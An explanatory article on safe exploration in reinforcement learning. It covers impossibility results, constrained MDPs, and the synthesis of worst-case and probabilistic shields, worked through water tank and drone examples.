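# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: shields that mask unsafe actions and improvement from a safe baseline policy

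## Why can an agent not explore safely without prior knowledge?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions with better scores. In safe exploration, the agent must also meet a safety requirement from its first attempt onward. Two families of methods aim to ensure this. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. A baseline method starts from behaviour already known to be safe and departs from it only as far as the collected data justify. Both need some knowledge before the first trial.

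For a robot vacuum cleaner, the *state* is its position in the house and its battery charge, the *actions* are moves in four directions, and the *reward* is the dust it picks up at each step. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one cleaning run of H steps, after which the owner puts the robot back on its dock. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next form a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the next state depends only on the current state and action. R(π) is the average total reward that π collects per episode. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the largest R(π).

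A new robot doesn't know the probabilities or the rewards, so it has to *explore*, taking actions that don't look best at the moment to find out what they do. One common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action every so often, and another, R-max, treats every untried action as if it gave the maximum reward. Neither is designed to avoid danger, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) noted. Most proofs that such rules eventually succeed assume that no mistake is permanent. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, list the usual forms of this assumption: losses are bounded, the environment resets after every episode, or the agent can reach any state from any other. None of these holds for a robot that breaks on the stairs and that nobody replaces.

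### Two houses that look the same

Suppose the robot stands in a hallway with a doorway on the left and one on the right. In the first house, the left doorway leads to a dusty living room and the right one to the stairs. In the second house, the two are swapped. The robot has no floor plan and no sensor for drops, so before its first move it has the same information in both houses. It therefore goes left with the same probability p in both. It falls with probability 1 − p in the first house and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so whatever learning algorithm the robot uses, it falls with probability at least one half in at least one of the houses.

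Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In their version, one action brings high reward forever and the other brings low reward forever. The robot is at risk even though each house has a perfectly safe policy, because it does not know which house it is in. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point in a more general setting, where the existence of a safe policy does not protect a learner that has not been told what the policy is.

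A safe fallback, such as the robot staying on its dock, prevents harm but does not by itself make learning possible. Liaw and Plaut quantify the resulting loss in a model where the agent sees a situation in each round and either commits to acting or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation is very unfamiliar, and there are two possible worlds. Acting earns 1 per round in the good world and −999 in the bad one. An agent that ever acts loses at least 999 in the bad world, while an agent that never acts forgoes 1,000 in the good world. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected loss, counting forgone reward, is at least about 500 whatever the agent does, and far more if it keeps acting in the bad world. That minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds, provided the situations are also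 correspondingly further from anything familiar.

Partial information may not be enough either. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that an agent that can ask a mentor for the right action is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if its questions become rarer and rarer relative to the number of steps. This is true even though a policy that avoids every catastrophe exists. The proof divides the range of possible situations into more sections than the agent has questions and sets the right action separately in each section, so the agent has to guess wherever it has not asked.

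*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a broader result about agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or too limited to destroy itself. It can still count as optimal, because this definition of optimality compares it with the best policy available from its current situation. A robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs is optimal in this sense because it can no longer do any better.

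These are worst-case results, and a robot near a real staircase usually has some warning, such as the sight of an edge. But that warning helps only if the robot already associates edges with falls, which is prior knowledge.

### What the agent can know beforehand

Plaut and colleagues describe three ways around this problem: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. The first avoids the problem without solving it, and the third requires a competent person to be available. Prior knowledge comes in two main kinds.

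The agent may have a model of the *safety-relevant dynamics*, the part of the environment's behaviour that determines whether a safety rule can be broken. For the vacuum cleaner, this is a floor plan showing the stairs, plus a description of how far the robot rolls after braking. The plan need not show where the dust is. It rules out one of the two houses, so the robot can avoid the dangerous doorway without ever trying it. Shields use this kind of knowledge. Engineers have long used a crude form of it by hard-coding prohibitions, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expresses doubt that anyone can list every possible failure this way in a complex domain.

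Or the agent may have a *safe baseline policy*, such as a cautious route that an older robot followed for years, which baseline methods use as their starting point. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, argue that such policies are often available, since driving has rule-based controllers and mobile phone networks have settings that human experts worked out. They add that an agent that starts with no information cannot ensure, with high probability, that it never breaks the constraint.

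But a route that avoids both doorways does not reveal which one leads to the stairs. Whether such a route can help the robot learn depends on what "safe" means.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Under the first meaning, *state-based safety*, the agent never enters an unsafe state, or enters one with at most a small probability η, the *risk threshold*. The agent must look ahead, because a state that is safe now can make a later violation unavoidable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the states that satisfy the safety constraints now from those in which the agent's policy will keep satisfying them. A robot rolling at full speed towards the top step is still on the floor, so its state is in the first set but not the second.

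The second meaning is *expected-cost safety*. The environment returns a *cost* alongside the reward, and the expected total cost per episode must stay at or below a limit τ. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the popular choice in research and describes constraints that must hold at every step as stricter and harder to learn under.

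A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still enter unsafe states. Suppose a fall costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the limit τ on expected cost per episode is 0.05. A policy that takes a short cut past the stairs and falls in 2% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.02, which is within the limit. Over 100 episodes, however, the probability of at least one fall is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Ruling out falls entirely through a cost limit requires τ = 0, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses on the ground that any positive limit permits some violations.

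| Requirement | Short-cut policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter an unsafe state | falls in 2% of episodes | broken |
| Expected cost at most τ = 0.05 | expected cost 0.02 | met |

The second meaning gives a baseline method room to learn. Suppose the baseline route has an expected cost of c0 = 0.01 and an episode can never cost more than 1. Before each episode, the robot chooses to try something new with probability p and otherwise follows the baseline. Even if trying something new always costs 1, the expected cost is (1 − p) × 0.01 + p × 1, which stays within the limit τ = 0.05 as long as p is no larger than about 0.04. The gap τ − c0, here 0.04, is the *safety margin*. It lets the robot try an unknown doorway in roughly 4 episodes out of 100.

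The robot will eventually fall in one of the two houses, as the impossibility argument implies. The method keeps falls rare enough to stay within the limit, but it relies on somebody repairing or replacing the robot before the next episode. If τ = 0, there is no margin, so the robot cannot try untested actions. Published baseline methods also need this margin, although they use the data much better than this random method does by judging rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically.

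### Constrained MDPs, regret and sample complexity

An MDP with a cost signal and a limit is a *constrained MDP*. Write C(π) for the expected total cost per episode under policy π. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ τ.

The solution, π⋆, is the best safe policy. The agent plays K episodes and chooses a policy πₖ before episode k, using what it saw in the earlier ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, require that C(πₖ) ≤ τ in all K episodes at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The small δ allows for bad luck in the data the agent learns from. Even when a policy satisfies the limit on average, the cost of a single episode can exceed τ.

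*Regret* is the reward that the agent gives up while it learns:

Reg(K) = Σₖ [R(π⋆) − R(πₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Some regret is acceptable, since a robot that cleans poorly in its first week does no damage. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the crux of safe exploration is that an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must stay safe throughout.

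For that reason, it matters how we add up *constraint violation*, the excess of C(πₖ) over τ. In a plain sum, a very cautious episode can offset a dangerous one. If the expected cost is 0.03 above the limit in every odd episode and 0.03 below it in every even one, the sum is zero even though half the policies were unsafe. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that driving too carefully today does not make up for crashing into a wall yesterday, so they count only the positive parts, Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − τ).

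*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes (or steps) an algorithm needs before it can return a policy whose reward is within ε of R(π⋆). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two requirements on that policy's cost. Relaxed feasibility lets the cost exceed the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no excess. Both requirements apply only to the returned policy, so an algorithm can meet even the strict one after running unsafe policies during learning.

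### The way back: Moldovan and Abbeel

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) is an early formal treatment that uses no explicit list of unsafe states and no cost limit. It starts from *ergodicity*, the assumption that some policy leads from any state to any other, which lets ordinary exploration ignore danger. The assumption fails for most physical systems because they break before they have explored much. People who learn a physical skill seem to allow for this. A novice with a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again, and a sensible skier stays out of a valley that has no lift.

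Moldovan and Abbeel give the agent a *belief*, a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work. They define an exploration policy as safe if, when somebody calls the agent back at a random moment, a return policy exists that brings it to its starting state with at least a chosen probability under this belief, the *safety level*.

Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy to work in all the environments the agent considers possible. If there are two possible environments, each with a different way back, the agent will not know which way to take, so they count the trip as unsafe. This is the two-house problem again, on the return journey. They also rejected simply marking some states or actions as forbidden, because the same action in the same state can belong to a safe plan and to an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. That objection applies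 when the agent accepts some risk, which can add up over visits. It has less force against a rule that the agent must never enter an unsafe state, because a list of allowed actions for each state is enough to enforce that rule.

Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that can be checked efficiently. The agent plans with the average of the possible environments and subtracts a penalty wherever it is uncertain about an action's outcome. It first computes the best policy for returning, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps return likely enough.

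They tried this on a simulated rover that explored 2 km by 1 km of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. With ordinary exploration, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. With a safety level of 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with 0.70 it was 35,975. These figures come from a single simulated site, but it makes sense that both safety levels did better than ordinary exploration, since a trapped rover learns nothing more. The rover also started with some prior knowledge, a rough height map from satellite measurements.

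A recognisable form of the baseline idea appeared soon afterwards in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014). The agent first imitates a teacher's safe demonstrations, then explores around them, and asks the teacher for an action whenever it reaches an unknown state. The first shield for reinforcement learning followed a few years later.

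## How is a shield computed when no violation is allowed?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a shield that allows only actions after which the agent can still keep to the safety rule forever. An algorithm computes the shield before the first trial, using the rule and a simplified model of the environment. If the model covers everything the environment can do, the agent never breaks the rule, however slowly or badly it learns.

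### Origins in hardware design

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) sought a way to protect controllers that are too complex to verify. Their example is the traffic light at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. Its controller may have to handle car sensors, pedestrian buttons, timers and the lights at other crossings, so proving the whole design correct may be infeasible. But only a few rules are critical: the two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

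Bloem and colleagues attach a shield to the controller's output. The shield passes each output on unchanged unless it would lead to a broken rule, and then substitutes another. Because the shield depends only on the rules, the same one works for any controller. The shield must also act at once. Earlier methods halted a program that was about to break a rule, or delayed its actions until they were known to be safe, but neither is possible at a busy crossing.

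A component that always showed red to both roads would satisfy all three rules, but no car would ever cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore require *correctness*, meaning that the combined system always keeps the rules, and *minimum interference*, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it must and as little as possible. The shield for reinforcement learning must meet the same two requirements.

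The hardware version assumes that the controller rarely fails. After a mistake, it tracks every output that could have been the one the controller was supposed to give, and it aims to hand back control within a fixed number of steps. Alshiekh and colleagues leave out the tracking and the step limit, and add a model of the environment. The traffic rules concern lights that the controller sets directly, but an agent that operates the valve of a water tank affects the water level only indirectly. Without a model, we would have to allow for the tank emptying in a second, so no valve setting would be safe.

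### The safety rule as an automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank as their running example. The tank holds up to 100 litres of hot water, and every second the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The agent isn't told how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so it has to learn by trial which levels use little energy. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

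Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step":

```
G(level > 0)  ∧  G(level < 100)
∧  G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧  G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

According to the second line, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

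The method handles only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation always shows after a finite number of steps. For example, it can handle "the tank will be full within an hour" but not "the tank will be full at some point", because no matter how much time has passed, the tank may still fill up later.

A standard algorithm turns a safety property in this logic into a *safety automaton*, a machine with a finite set of states Q that reads one observation and one action per step and then moves to a new state. A sequence of events satisfies the property if the automaton never leaves F, its set of safe states. The automaton needs several states because whether the agent may close the valve now depends on when it last opened it, which cannot be inferred from the current water level. Six memory states are enough for the tank, one for each combination of valve position (open or closed)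 and time in that position (one second, two seconds, or at least three). An action that cuts a three-second period short sends the automaton to an error state. The automaton distinguishes only three ranges of water level: below 1, from 1 to 99, and above 99.

### The abstraction of the environment

The rule automaton does not describe how the valve affects the water, so Alshiekh and colleagues use a second automaton, the *abstraction*, for this. It reads labels instead of full states. An observer function f maps each real state s to a label f(s) that contains what matters for safety, here the water level.

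The abstraction has its own set of safe states. Formally, every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce must keep the abstraction inside that set. The abstraction must therefore allow every event that can happen in reality, though it may also allow events that never do. It contains no probabilities or rewards, and it can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states.

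For the tank, the abstraction follows from the flow rates. With the valve open, the level rises by between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2 litres per second. With the valve closed, it falls by between 0 and 1 litre per second. The abstraction omits the heater because its energy use cannot make the tank overflow.

### The game against the environment

The next step combines the two automata into a *safety game*. A game state g = (q, m) consists of a state q of the rule automaton and a state m of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks an observation ℓ, the agent picks an action a, and both automata move to their next states, which gives the new game state δ(g, ℓ, a). The agent wins if the rule automaton never reaches its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the agent's plan works for every sequence of events that the abstraction allows.

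The one exception is that the agent wins automatically if the observations contradict the abstraction, for example if the level jumps by 5 litres in a second. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting state a *paradise state*. Without this exception, the opponent could win with moves that are impossible in reality, and the computation would classify every state as unsafe. The exception also means that the shield no longer guarantees safety once the real environment has departed from the abstraction.

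Alshiekh and colleagues merge all error states into one state and all paradise states into another, which leaves a game with 602 states for the tank. This matches six valve histories times 100 water levels, plus the two merged states.

### Computing the winning region backwards

The *winning region* W is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm collects the states that do not belong to it, the dangerous ones, starting from the unsafe states and working backwards:

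1. Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states.
2. Form Dᵢ₊₁ from Dᵢ by adding every state g for which the environment has an observation ℓ such that δ(g, ℓ, a) is in Dᵢ for every action a.
3. Stop when a round adds nothing. All states outside the final set D form the winning region W.

The procedure must stop because there are finitely many states and each round except the last adds at least one. The result is a *fixpoint*, a set that another round would not change. The environment can force a violation within i steps from any state added in round i. If a state was never added, the agent can start there and reply to every observation in a way that keeps it outside D indefinitely.

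The running time is linear in the size of the game, O(n + e) for n states and e transitions. The program avoids searching all the states again in every round by keeping a count, for each state and observation, of the actions that do not yet lead into D. When a state joins D, the program lowers the counts of the states that lead to it, and a state joins as soon as one of its counts reaches zero. The program therefore handles each transition only once. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the whole shield in less than a second for the tank and in 2 seconds for a robot on a 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs. However, the number of game states can grow as fast as the product of the sizes of the two automata, so the computation can still take long for a complicated environment.

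*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025) describes the same algorithm for a game in which the agent moves first. In this version, a state is dangerous if every action has at least one outcome in D. For example, a drone flies between buildings in a southwest wind that can turn a move north or east into a diagonal one. In one cell beside a building, moving east always hits the building, while moving north hits it only if the wind pushes the drone sideways. With only these two moves to choose from, the drone is in a dangerous state before it hits anything. The order of moves changes how we write the game down, but the idea is the same, since the opponent can always choose the worst outcome that the model allows.

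### The water tank by hand

In the agent-first version of the tank example, the agent sets the valve at the start of each second, and then the water level changes. Suppose the level is a whole number of litres, and levels below 1 or above 99 are unsafe.

In round 1, the algorithm finds the states in which the agent has no choice of action and the next second may violate the safety requirement. If the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds, it must stay closed, so a tank at level 1 can run dry. If the valve has been open for only one or two seconds, it must stay open, so a tank at level 98 or 99 can reach 100 or more.

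Round 2 goes one second further back. If the level is 2 and the valve has been closed for one second, it must stay closed for two more. After the first of these, the level may be 1, which is a dangerous state from round 1. Likewise, if the level is 96 or 97 and the valve has been open for one second, the level may reach 98 or 99 with another second to wait before the valve can close. Round 3 adds no states. The final set D contains nine dangerous states besides the unsafe ones, which fits the remark by Alshiekh and colleagues that most states of their game are winning and a few are not.

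Opening the valve at level x commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level reaches x + 3 × 2 = x + 6. This must be at most 99, so the agent may open the valve only when x is at most 93. Closing the valve at level x commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the level can fall to x − 3. This must be at least 1, so the agent may close the valve only when x is at least 4.

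| How long the valve has held its setting | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 | only open |
| | 2 to 93 | open or stay closed |
| | 94 to 99 | only stay closed |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 3 | only stay open |
| | 4 to 97 | close or stay open |
| | 98 to 99 | only close |

When the water gets too low, the shield forces the valve open and keeps it open until the level reaches 4. If 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out every second, the level doesn't rise and the valve stays open, which breaks no rule.

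The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve at level 97. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow this, because the tank would hold at most 99 litres by then. But the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow in the first of them. The shield also blocks closing the valve at level 3, although the tank would run dry only if a full litre flowed out in each of the next three seconds.

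### The pre-shield and the post-shield

Once W is known, the rest of the construction only requires looking up transitions. The shield tracks the current game state g. In each step, it reads the label ℓ of the current real state and checks which actions lead to a state in W. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to use the result of this check.

A *pre-shield* gives the agent the full set of allowed actions, and the agent chooses one of them:

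λ(g, ℓ) = {a : δ(g, ℓ, a) ∈ W}.

A *post-shield* receives the agent's chosen action a and returns the action to carry out:

λ(g, ℓ, a) = a if δ(g, ℓ, a) ∈ W, and otherwise a′,

where a′ is some action with δ(g, ℓ, a′) ∈ W. The designer can choose a′ freely but must fix the choice in advance. In both cases, the shield then moves to the game state that the executed action leads to.

Suppose the tank is at level 95 and the valve has been closed for ten seconds. A pre-shield offers the agent only "stay closed". A post-shield waits for the agent's choice and replaces "open" with "stay closed". With only two actions, the result is the same. With more actions, a pre-shield lets the agent choose among the safe ones, while a plain post-shield chooses the replacement for an unsafe action itself. To give the agent more influence over the replacement, Alshiekh and colleagues let it submit a ranked list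 of actions, and the post-shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. The post-shield picks an action that is not on the list only if every listed action is unsafe.

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield often depends on practical circumstances. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield can be added even to an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The agent can also be a person. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) uses the pre-shield construction to give a human operator a list of safe commands for an autonomous system.

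The shield generally has to stay in place after training. A post-shield replaces every unsafe action the agent chooses during training, so the agent may never learn to avoid those actions, and its final policy may still include them.

### Why the agent never breaks the rule

A correct shield must ensure that every sequence of events the agent, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the rule, and that the agent always has an action available. Both properties follow from how the algorithm constructs W.

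Suppose the game starts in W. For every observation, each state in W has at least one action that leads back into W, or the algorithm would have moved that state to D. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty. Since the shield allows only these actions, the game stays in W. The rule can be broken in W only if the environment has already contradicted the abstraction, so if the abstraction is correct, the agent never breaks the rule.

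The argument holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, whether it acts at random, is a neural network in its first minute of training, or tries to cause an overflow. It also doesn't depend on how likely any event is, so the guarantee is much stronger than a limit on expected cost.

But the proof holds only if the game starts in W. If the tank starts at level 1 with a valve that closed a second ago, no shield can guarantee that the rule will hold, so the designer has to weaken the rule or start from a different state. The labels also have to be correct, since a stuck level gauge would make the shield look up the wrong state. Most importantly, the abstraction has to include everything the real environment can do. If the pump sometimes delivers 3 litres per second and the abstraction omits this, the shield will allow the valve to open at level 93, which can bring the tank to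 102 litres.

### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

*Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if every correct shield built from the same information would have to block it. A shield that never let the agent open or close anything would not be useful, and in the tank example it would also be unsafe.

To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues take an action that the shield blocks and construct an environment in which allowing it would be a mistake. This environment picks each step's outcome uniformly at random from those the abstraction allows. It is consistent with the abstraction and with everything the agent has seen so far, so the shield cannot distinguish it from the real one. The shield blocked the action because the opponent in the game could force a violation after it. A violation of a safety property takes only finitely many steps, so the random outcomes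 have some chance of matching the opponent's moves until the violation occurs. Allowing the action therefore creates a positive probability of a violation, whatever the agent does next.

Suppose the agent opens the tank's valve at 94 litres and must leave it open for three seconds. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres with equal probability. The probability that it rises by 2 litres every time, and so reaches 100 litres, is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or nearly 4%. A shield that allowed this action could not guarantee safety in every tank that fits the description.

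The real tank's pump may never deliver more than 1.5 litres per second. Opening the valve at level 94 would then bring the water to at most 98.5 litres, which is harmless. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction allows for 2 litres per second. With the correct figure, the limit would rise from 93 to 94.5 litres. So the shield is the least restrictive one for a given abstraction, but a rough abstraction can still make it block many harmless actions.

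Adding possible events to the abstraction makes it more likely that correctness holds in reality, but it also shrinks the set of actions the agent may try. The game treats an event with a probability of one in a billion the same way as one that happens every second, so in an extreme case, the abstraction includes so many rare events that W is empty and no shield exists.

### Supervisory control and theorem proving

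The idea of disabling dangerous actions and leaving the remaining choices to another controller is older than shields. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) place shielding within supervisory control theory, citing a 1987 paper by Ramadge and Wonham. In this theory, a high-level controller may disable certain actions of lower-level controllers. A pre-shield does the same to a learning agent. The agent differs from an ordinary low-level controller mainly in that its behaviour changes as it learns, but this does not affect the method, which does not depend on the agent's internal workings.

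Fulton and Platzer (2018) independently developed a related method called justified speculative control. It applies to continuous settings, where positions and speeds can take any value, and relies on a theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks logical proofs. The fixpoint algorithm needs a finite list of states, so a designer applying it to a car must first divide speeds and distances into intervals. By contrast, a proof about the formula for braking distance covers every speed at once.

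## How does a shield work when some risk cannot be removed?

A probabilistic shield blocks an action only if the probability that it leads to an unsafe state exceeds a risk threshold η, so it can be used even where every action carries some risk. However, the simplest version limits the risk of each action separately, so the risk over a whole run can be well above η.

### Why the worst case can forbid everything

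Suppose a drone is in a row of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from west to east, with a building directly east of cell 3. In each step, the drone can move one cell west, hover, or move one cell east, but it cannot move west from cell 1. With probability 0.1, a gust overrides the command and carries the drone one cell east.

In the worst-case game, the wind is an opponent that may blow at every step. It can carry the drone from cell 1 into the building in three steps, whatever the drone does. Every cell is therefore dangerous, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. Unreliable equipment has the same effect. If the valve of the water tank can stick, the opponent makes it stick every time. Könighofer and colleagues consider it too optimistic to leave such failures out of the model and too pessimistic to assume they always happen, so they give each failure a probability.

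A shield that uses probabilities must also limit how far ahead it looks, because rare events become certain over unlimited time. Three gusts in a row have a probability of only 0.1³ = 0.001, but they are enough to crash the drone from any cell, and a drone that flies forever will meet them with probability 1. Over unlimited time, hovering in cell 1 is as risky as flying into the building. The shield therefore looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, called the *horizon* h. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs. If the model comes from data, its errors also build up as the horizon grows, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives as another reason to keep the horizon short.

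### The minimum risk within h steps

Let vₕ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s if the agent acts as safely as it can. The following recursion gives this probability, along with the risk of each action:

```
v₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

riskₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · vₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

vₕ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the smallest riskₕ(s, a) over all actions a
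```

The shield allows action a in state s if riskₕ(s, a) ≤ η. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) implements this rule in a software library that computes shields. As in the worst-case game, the calculation works backwards from the unsafe states and assumes that the agent takes its best action, but it averages over the possible outcomes instead of considering only the worst one. The running time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

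The drone's risk with no steps left is 0 in all three cells. With one step left, the drone can crash only if it is in cell 3, so v₁(3) = 0.1, while v₁(1) and v₁(2) are 0.

With two steps left, the best actions in cell 2 are to move west or hover. Either way, a gust carries the drone to cell 3 with probability 0.1, where the last step has a risk of 0.1, so v₂(2) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In cell 3, the best action is to move west, which gives v₂(3) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Cell 1 is still too far from the building, so v₂(1) = 0.

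With three steps left, moving west from cell 3 ends in a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to cell 2 with two steps to go. Its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. Hovering there costs more, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, because the drone is still next to the building afterwards. The same calculation for the other actions gives these three-step risks:

| Cell | Move west | Hover | Move east |
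|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.19 | 1 |

With η = 0.05, the shield allows both actions in cell 1 and blocks only the move east in cell 2. No action passes in cell 3.

The drone can end up in cell 3 even though the shield never lets it fly there on purpose. The 0.019 risk of hovering in cell 2 is an average over two outcomes. Nine times out of ten the drone stays where it is, and one time in ten a gust pushes it into cell 3, next to the building. A worst-case shield never lets this happen, but a probabilistic one needs a fallback for such states. Könighofer and colleagues mention a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. The pre-shield in Pranger and Könighofer's library uses the safest action, so in cell 3 it allows only the move west.

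The horizon also affects which actions the shield allows. With h = 1, moving east from cell 2 has a risk of 0, because the drone cannot hit the building until the following step. A shield with that horizon would allow the move at any η.

### Comparing an action with the safest alternative

Jansen and colleagues use a *relative* threshold. Their shield finds the lowest risk available in the current state and allows every action whose risk is at most r times as high. The safest action always passes, so every state has at least one allowed action. With r = 1, only the safest actions remain, and a larger r permits more. They write δ = 1/r and call the result a δ-shield.

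For the drone, r = 2 gives a limit of 0.218 in cell 3, so the shield allows both moving west and hovering. In cell 1, the limit is only 0.002, so the shield blocks moving east, which has a risk of 0.01, even though it permits a risk of 0.19 in cell 3. If a state has an action with no risk, the relative rule blocks every action that has any, however small. A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action but can treat equal risks differently in different states. An absolute threshold applies the same limit everywhere, which can leave the agent with no allowed action.

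Jansen and colleagues also adjust the shield during training. If the agent's performance stops improving, they loosen the threshold slightly, then restore it once the agent makes progress again. The stored risks stay the same, so this takes no new computation.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its 300 training games without the shield and 84% with it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it won 1% without the shield and 7% with it. With four ghosts, it never won, with or without the shield. They explain that several ghosts can encircle the player, and that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep it from being trapped at some point in the game.

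### How small risks add up

The shields described so far evaluate each action using only the current state, so they do not account for the risks the agent has already taken.

Könighofer and colleagues show the consequence with a run of four steps. In each step, the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The probability of reaching an unsafe state over the run must not exceed 0.1. Taking B once uses up the whole limit. Taking it twice raises the total risk to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and taking it in every step raises the total to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

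Suppose the agent took B in the first step and nothing happened. Könighofer and colleagues consider three possible rules for the second step:

| Rule | Does the shield allow B in the second step? | Highest total risk over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Check each action separately | yes | 34% |
| Count earlier risks | only if the agent chose A in the first step | 10% |
| Never allow B | no | 0% |

A shield that checks each action separately allows B because the agent could still take A from then on, which would keep the further risk at 0.1. The same reasoning applies in the third and fourth steps. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the total risk can exceed the limit, but they prefer this rule because it follows the idea of the winning region and takes little computation. In their drone simulations, a lower η led to fewer collisions, so the rule reduces risk in practice.

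Never allowing B works here because A has no risk. In a windy street, where every action has some risk, the same rule would block every action even if safe policies exist. Jansen and colleagues discuss a related strict rule, which rates each action by its risk if the agent makes the worst possible decisions afterwards. In the four-step example, this rule would block even A in the first step, because three later uses of B would bring the total risk to 27%.

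*Permissive policies* count earlier risks, and Könighofer and colleagues cite work on them by Dräger and colleagues (2015) and Junges and colleagues (2016). Such a policy gives the agent sets of actions to choose from, small enough that the agent meets the limit whichever actions it picks. Könighofer and colleagues object that these policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they count past risks even when nothing went wrong.

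Whether that last objection is fair depends on what the limit is for. Surviving the first step does not make an agent more likely to crash in the second. But an operator who sends out 1,000 drones and accepts 100 crashes will lose about 344 if all of them take B at every step, even though the shield allowed each action.

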